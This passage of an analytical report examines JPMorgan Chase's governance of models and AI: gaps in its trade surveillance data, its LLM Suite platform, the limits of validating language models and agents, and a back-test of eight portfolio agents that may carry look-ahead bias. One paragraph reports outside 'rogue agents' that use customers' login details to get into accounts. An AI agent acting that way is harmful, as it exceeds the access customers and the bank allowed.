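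These findings concern missing data, not a faulty AI model, but missing data could make any model less effective. Suppose a surveillance model catches 95% of the suspicious orders it receives, but a bad feed leaves out 40% of all orders. If suspicious orders are equally common in the missing data, the model catches only 57% of all suspicious orders (0.95 × 0.60). A validator who tests the model on the orders it received will still measure 95%.

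A much simpler check, comparing message totals, would find the problem. If the exchange sent ten million messages and the bank recorded six million, four million are missing. SR 26-2 does not count such ordinary arithmetic as a model, so the bank needs good data controls as well as good model reviews. The data controls have to cover even the sources that everyone trusts.

The case provides little evidence about Heitsenrether's own performance, because most of the failures occurred and were discovered before the bank created her post. It is more useful for judging the data governance she inherited and how well the bank repaired it.

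### How much has the bank fixed?

The OCC ordered the bank to correct the problems and hire an independent party to assess its surveillance. The bank also had to obtain the agency's non-objection before connecting to new venues, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade*. The CFTC also required a consultant.

In a February 2024 filing quoted by Banking Dive, the bank said it had improved its list of venues and its checks for complete data in the commercial and investment bank. It also said it had nearly finished reviewing the trading it had missed and had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market. The bank told the CFTC that it had closed all the gaps by 2023, although other repairs to the surveillance programme were still under way in early 2024. The improvements were in a business line, which suggests that firmwide data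 standards depend heavily on the staff who apply them.

Both banking regulators have since lifted their orders. *Fed Terminates 3 Actions Against Credit Suisse, JPMorgan* (Price, 2025) reports that the Federal Reserve announced in December 2025 that it had ended its action. Banking Dive wrote the following April that it had seen no indication of this, but the earlier report is more specific. The OCC ended its corrective order on March 30, 2026, stating only that the bank's safety and soundness and its compliance with the law no longer required it (*Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2026).

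This is the best outside evidence that the bank's controls improved, since the regulators could examine records that the public cannot see. It does not prove that the bank fixed everything, because the OCC (2026) ends an order when a bank has complied with every part of it, but also when the remaining parts have become outdated or irrelevant, or when the OCC moves them into a new order. The agency did not say which reason applied here. The Markets Compliance Committee was still in place when the bank issued its proxy statement a week later, although the board's practice is to disband such committees once they have achieved their purpose.

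### First place in the Evident AI Index

By 2025, Evident had ranked JPMorgan Chase first among large banks in AI for three years, according to American Banker. The Evident AI Index compares 50 banks on talent, innovation, leadership and transparency. It relies heavily on public information, such as employees' professional profiles, research papers, patents and what the banks publish about their AI work.

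A high rank is good evidence that a bank has skilled people and takes AI seriously. Both should help the bank control its use of AI, because a bank without machine-learning experts cannot review machine-learning models properly. The transparency score also gives banks a reason to explain how they try to use AI responsibly.

But Evident gives credit for a published policy whether or not employees follow it, and for a research paper on explainability even if no reviewer ever uses the method. It cannot tell from public information how many models MRGR has rejected, how many are in use under an exception or how long a business takes to correct a fault. It also could not have compared an exchange's order messages with the bank's surveillance records. Three regulators fined the bank in 2024 for failing to make that comparison, and the bank held first place in Evident's ranking that year.

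## How does the bank control generative AI and agents?

A credit model does one job, and MRGR can eventually judge it by comparing its predictions with actual defaults. A large language model may draft an email, summarise a contract and write code in one morning, and often no later event shows whether the summary was right. The bank therefore has to rely more on controlling how employees access these models and what the models can access.

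### One platform, many models

Employees use language models through LLM Suite, an internal platform that the bank released in the summer of 2024. The platform passes each employee's request to an outside supplier's model and returns the answer. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street's AI productivity war* (2024) reports that the first models came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Because the platform is separate from the models, the bank can replace a model without giving employees a new tool. CeFPro's *Inside JPMorgan's AI push* (2025) reports that Derek Waldron, the chief analytics officer, told CNBC that the bank updates the platform every eight weeks.

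The bank first opened the platform to more than 60,000 employees. By mid-May 2025, 200,000 people were using it, according to American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*. In February 2026, Dimon told investors that 150,000 people used it every week, in remarks published by JPMorganChase. The earlier figure may include people who used the platform only occasionally, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that use had fallen.

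Dimon added that these employees think they each save four hours a week. That would total 600,000 hours a week, equal to the work of 15,000 full-time staff. But the bank leaves the saving out of its financial estimates because, Dimon said, "it's too vague".

The bank describes its controls in general terms. JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 "Innovation of the Year" by American Banker* (2025) mentions a "secure environment". Piepszak (2026) wrote in *Letter to Shareholders* that the bank connects models to well-governed data, with safeguards for clients, the firm and the financial system.

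If an employee pastes a client's secret merger plans into a public chatbot, they go to a company that may have no obligations to the bank. A gateway can record the request, block certain kinds of data and limit searches to files the employee is already allowed to open. It can also cut off a faulty model for everyone at once. The bank's descriptions are too general to show which of these controls it uses, and none of the controls ensures that the model's answer is correct.

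### From answering questions to taking action

In the same letter, Piepszak announced the Employee Assistant, an agent that lets employees "get help and take action across the firm". An employee has a chance to notice a chatbot's wrong answer before using it, but an agent might change the wrong record before anyone looks.

The bank also uses generative AI in its own control work. In JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs asset and wealth management, describes an AI tool with 80 specific prompts that her business developed. It started with 200 people who each had to read 50 or more pages, compare documents and ask the right questions about controls. The tool has since spread to 3,000 people, and the bank has identified at least 3,000 more who could use it.

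Erdoes said the tool made the work safer and less prone to error, which is plausible because tired people miss things late in long documents. But 3,000 people using the same prompts may all miss the same thing, whereas 200 people reading separately will tend to miss different things. The bank should therefore review the prompts as carefully as it reviews a model.

In June 2026 Waldron told CNBC that agents could now work without a person for "an hour or two" instead of a few minutes, and would eventually run for days and then weeks. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) reports that the bank planned to introduce such agents later in the year. In the private bank, AI systems can already study markets, clients' holdings and research overnight.

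CNBC's reporter took the plan as a sign that the technology was close to clearing the "security and governance hurdles" at large companies, but there is little evidence for this. Waldron was discussing how long agents can work, not the permissions and limits on decisions that Heitsenrether said did not yet exist in 2025. The bank's technology strategists did take up her other worry, the data that agents use, and described giving agents the right context as the task for 2026, according to JPMorganChase's *Key takeaways from Innovation Week 2026* (2026).

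The bank has a firmer policy on other companies' agents. On October 13, 2026, Dimon said it would not let "just any outside agent" in, because "you don't want rogue agents". Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, gives the example of Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September. A spokesperson told Hong that the bank blocks any outside agent it detects using customers' login details to try to get into accounts. The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which pass account data to other companies. So customers may be able to let an agent see their balance, but not log in as them.

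The policy depends on detecting agents, which is difficult when an agent uses a real customer's password. Meta is developing a standard way for agents to identify themselves, though criminals would have no reason to use it. Another approach is to admit agents but limit what they can do. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers trade through ChatGPT and similar assistants, but customers must approve each trade and the assistants cannot withdraw money. None of the rogue-agent incidents that Hong describes involved JPMorgan Chase's own agents.

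### Why ordinary validation fits badly

Validators normally examine a model's design, compare its estimates with what happened and monitor it in use. Language models make all three harder.

The supplier designs the model and usually keeps its training data and internal workings secret. The bank's reviewers can test the model from outside but cannot check whether its developers made sensible choices. Even with full access, they would find a model with billions of numerical settings far harder to explain than a credit model.

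Comparing answers with outcomes works only when there is a right answer. Two good lawyers would summarise the same loan contract differently, and both summaries could be fine. The dangerous mistake may be leaving out a clause, which a reader will not notice without checking the contract.

Experts can check a sample of answers instead. Suppose they check 300 summaries and find no serious mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, they would have about a 5% chance of getting that result (0.99³⁰⁰), so they couldn't confidently rule out that rate. If 150,000 employees each made ten requests a week, a 1% error rate would mean 15,000 serious mistakes a week. The experts would also learn little from these summaries about how well the model writes code.

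Any such result goes out of date quickly. The bank would update LLM Suite six times in the year it takes to count the defaults needed to check a credit model's predictions. A supplier may also change a model without changing its name. The bank can reduce the problem by insisting on a fixed version, but only until the supplier retires that version.

Small errors also build up over an agent's many steps. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time.

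Real agents catch some of their own errors, so these figures may be too pessimistic. But an early error can also make the final result wrong even if every later step is done correctly. An agent that starts from an outdated contract may calculate everything correctly and still pay the wrong amount. Testing each step separately would not reveal this. A sensible control is to have a person check the contract and the amount before the agent sends any money, because a mistake is hard to reverse after that.

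### Eight agents against a 60-40 portfolio

A team of the bank's strategists led by Thomas Salopek built eight AI agents to divide money between stocks and bonds, and published the results in a note on July 9, 2026. They compared the agents with a common benchmark, a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and with an older, rules-based model from the bank.

The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Finance News Network's *JPMorgan Tests AI for Ambitious Capital Allocation*. Each agent classified the market into one of four states and then chose how much to hold of each asset:

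- Goldilocks, which usually means steady growth with low inflation.
- Reflation, when growth and inflation pick up.
- Stagflation, when growth is weak but inflation is high.
- Risk-off, when investors sell risky assets and look for safety.

The team ran a back-test, applying each strategy to about two decades of past markets. All eight agents beat both the 60-40 portfolio and the rules-based model. The best one beat the 60-40 portfolio by 0.7 percentage points a year, and its returns varied less.

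Compounding makes that lead larger than it looks. If the 60-40 portfolio earned 8% a year, $100 would grow to $466 in 20 years. At 8.7%, it would grow to $530, or 14% more.

But the researchers could not rule out that the agents had "essentially cheated", as Shaw (2026) put it in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*. The most likely way is look-ahead bias, the use of information that nobody had at the time. An agent deciding what to hold in August 2008 should have only the data available that month. If its language model was trained on text from later years, that text included many accounts of the crash that followed. This can bias the agent's decisions even if it recalls no prices, as long as the model associates the conditions of that summer with a crash.

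One such memory could account for the best agent's entire lead. Suppose stocks halve in a crash while bonds hold their value, and an agent cuts its stocks from 60% to 40% just beforehand:

| | 60-40 portfolio | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks after the crash | $30 | $20 |
| Bonds | $40 | $60 |
| Total, from $100 | $70 | $80 |

The agent is now 14% ahead, and will still be 14% ahead at the end of the 20 years if it returns to 60-40 at the bottom of the market and copies the benchmark from then on. Its whole lead would come from one decision that it could not repeat in a future crash, even though its record would look like two decades of skill.

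Instructing a model not to use any knowledge of events after the test date does not reliably remove this bias. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), a paper on the bias, uses a standard prompt of this kind only as a starting point for testing stronger remedies. Removing dates from the data may help, but a model could still recognise 2008 from the pattern of prices and interest rates.

Other studies suggest that the problem can be large. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes *Profit Mirage*, a study that tested trading agents on data from before and after their models' training ended. On the later data, the best agents lost at least half of their performance, and many had no measurable advantage left. *MemTrial* (2026) tests ways for portfolio agents to learn from experience. In one set of its tests, no existing language-model method beat an equal split among the assets, and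 the paper's own method roughly matched the equal split. These results make the eight wins out of eight by JPMorgan Chase's agents weaker evidence of skill, though they do not show that the agents cheated.

The eight wins are also not independent evidence. The agents used models from two companies, which probably trained them on much of the same text, so they could all benefit from the same information about 2008. The rules-based model may also reflect some hindsight, since the people who wrote its rules may have known what happened.

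The steadier returns may also simply reflect a smaller holding in stocks. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes another portfolio run by agents, which fell less than a 60-40 benchmark, and attributes this largely to its holding only 44.9% in stocks. The paper also acknowledges that the system "cannot be cleanly backtested". Anyone judging the bank's agents would need to know how much they held in stocks on average.

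The cleanest test would use only market data from after the models' training ended, but it would take far longer than the bank would keep using the same model. Suppose an agent beats the benchmark by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 3 points. After 20 years, the standard error of that average would be 0.67 points (3 ÷ √20), almost as large as the lead itself. The lead would take about 73 years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

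The strategists wrote that they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent", according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests*. They also acknowledged a danger that testing a single agent would not reveal. Li's *AI基金经理更厉害*, a Chinese report on the study, explains that if many firms use similar models, they may all sell at once and make a crash worse.

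### What can examiners still ask?

SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, so the bank has to control them through its general risk management. On May 1, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to support banks' use of these systems, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

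Examiners can still ask who approved an agent, what data it can open and who can stop it. But they have less to measure the answers against, because the OCC withdrew both the old guidance and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook.

As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have issued the request for information on AI that they promised, so the bank and its trade groups have had no formal request to answer. Meanwhile, JPMorgan Chase, whose agents have run for minutes, is planning agents that run for hours.

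Each bank is now setting its own standard for generative AI while it expands its use, and the public cannot compare those standards. Regulators have a reasonable case for waiting, since detailed rules written in April might have been out of date by the summer. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that banks must manage the risks even without such rules.

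Lawsuits may give banks another reason to control generative AI. US lawsuits related to the technology rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The percentage is so high partly because few people used generative AI in 2021. Standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover, which is a more practical concern for a bank than the percentage.

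### Relying on outside suppliers

The bank remains responsible for what it does with a supplier's model. In guidance issued in 2023, the three banking agencies told banks to vet suppliers, set clear contract terms, monitor suppliers' work and plan for the end of the relationship. LLM Suite should help with planning for the end, because the bank can switch models if a supplier fails or raises its prices. But a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so the bank would have to retest its important uses after a switch.

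Patrick Opet, the bank's chief information security officer, wrote an open letter in April 2025 urging suppliers to put security ahead of rushing out new features. The letter was mainly about software that companies rent over the internet, but Opet argued that AI increases the danger. He gave the example of an AI calendar tool connected to a company's email. An attacker who breaks into the tool may be able to read the email too. The letter has no separate list of requirements for AI, so it is better evidence of the bank's concern about access than of how it vets language models.

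Suppliers now offer to provide more of the system. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a set of ready-made agents for large banks at an event where Dimon appeared with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time*). A bank that buys such an agent also depends on the supplier for how the agent plans a task and when it asks for help. JPMorgan works with Anthropic on security through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to find flaws in software.

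### What the bank tells investors

In his 2026 shareholder letter, Dimon warns that AI will bring "serious new risks", including deepfakes, misinformation and cybersecurity weaknesses. He considers them manageable if companies, regulators and governments prepare, according to the extract in Markets Media. These are mostly dangers that AI poses to everyone, rather than possible failures of the bank's own systems.

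In a heading in *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders*, Dimon (2026) calls for implementing AI "properly and fast". Piepszak gives investors a way to judge the speed by reporting that new products now take weeks or months instead of years and that the technology budget for 2026 is about $19.8 billion. As for implementing AI properly, she commits to security that will "evolve, and scale" along with AI agents, but she gives no figures for how often the bank's agents make mistakes, how many actions need a person's approval or how many proposed uses the bank has turned down.
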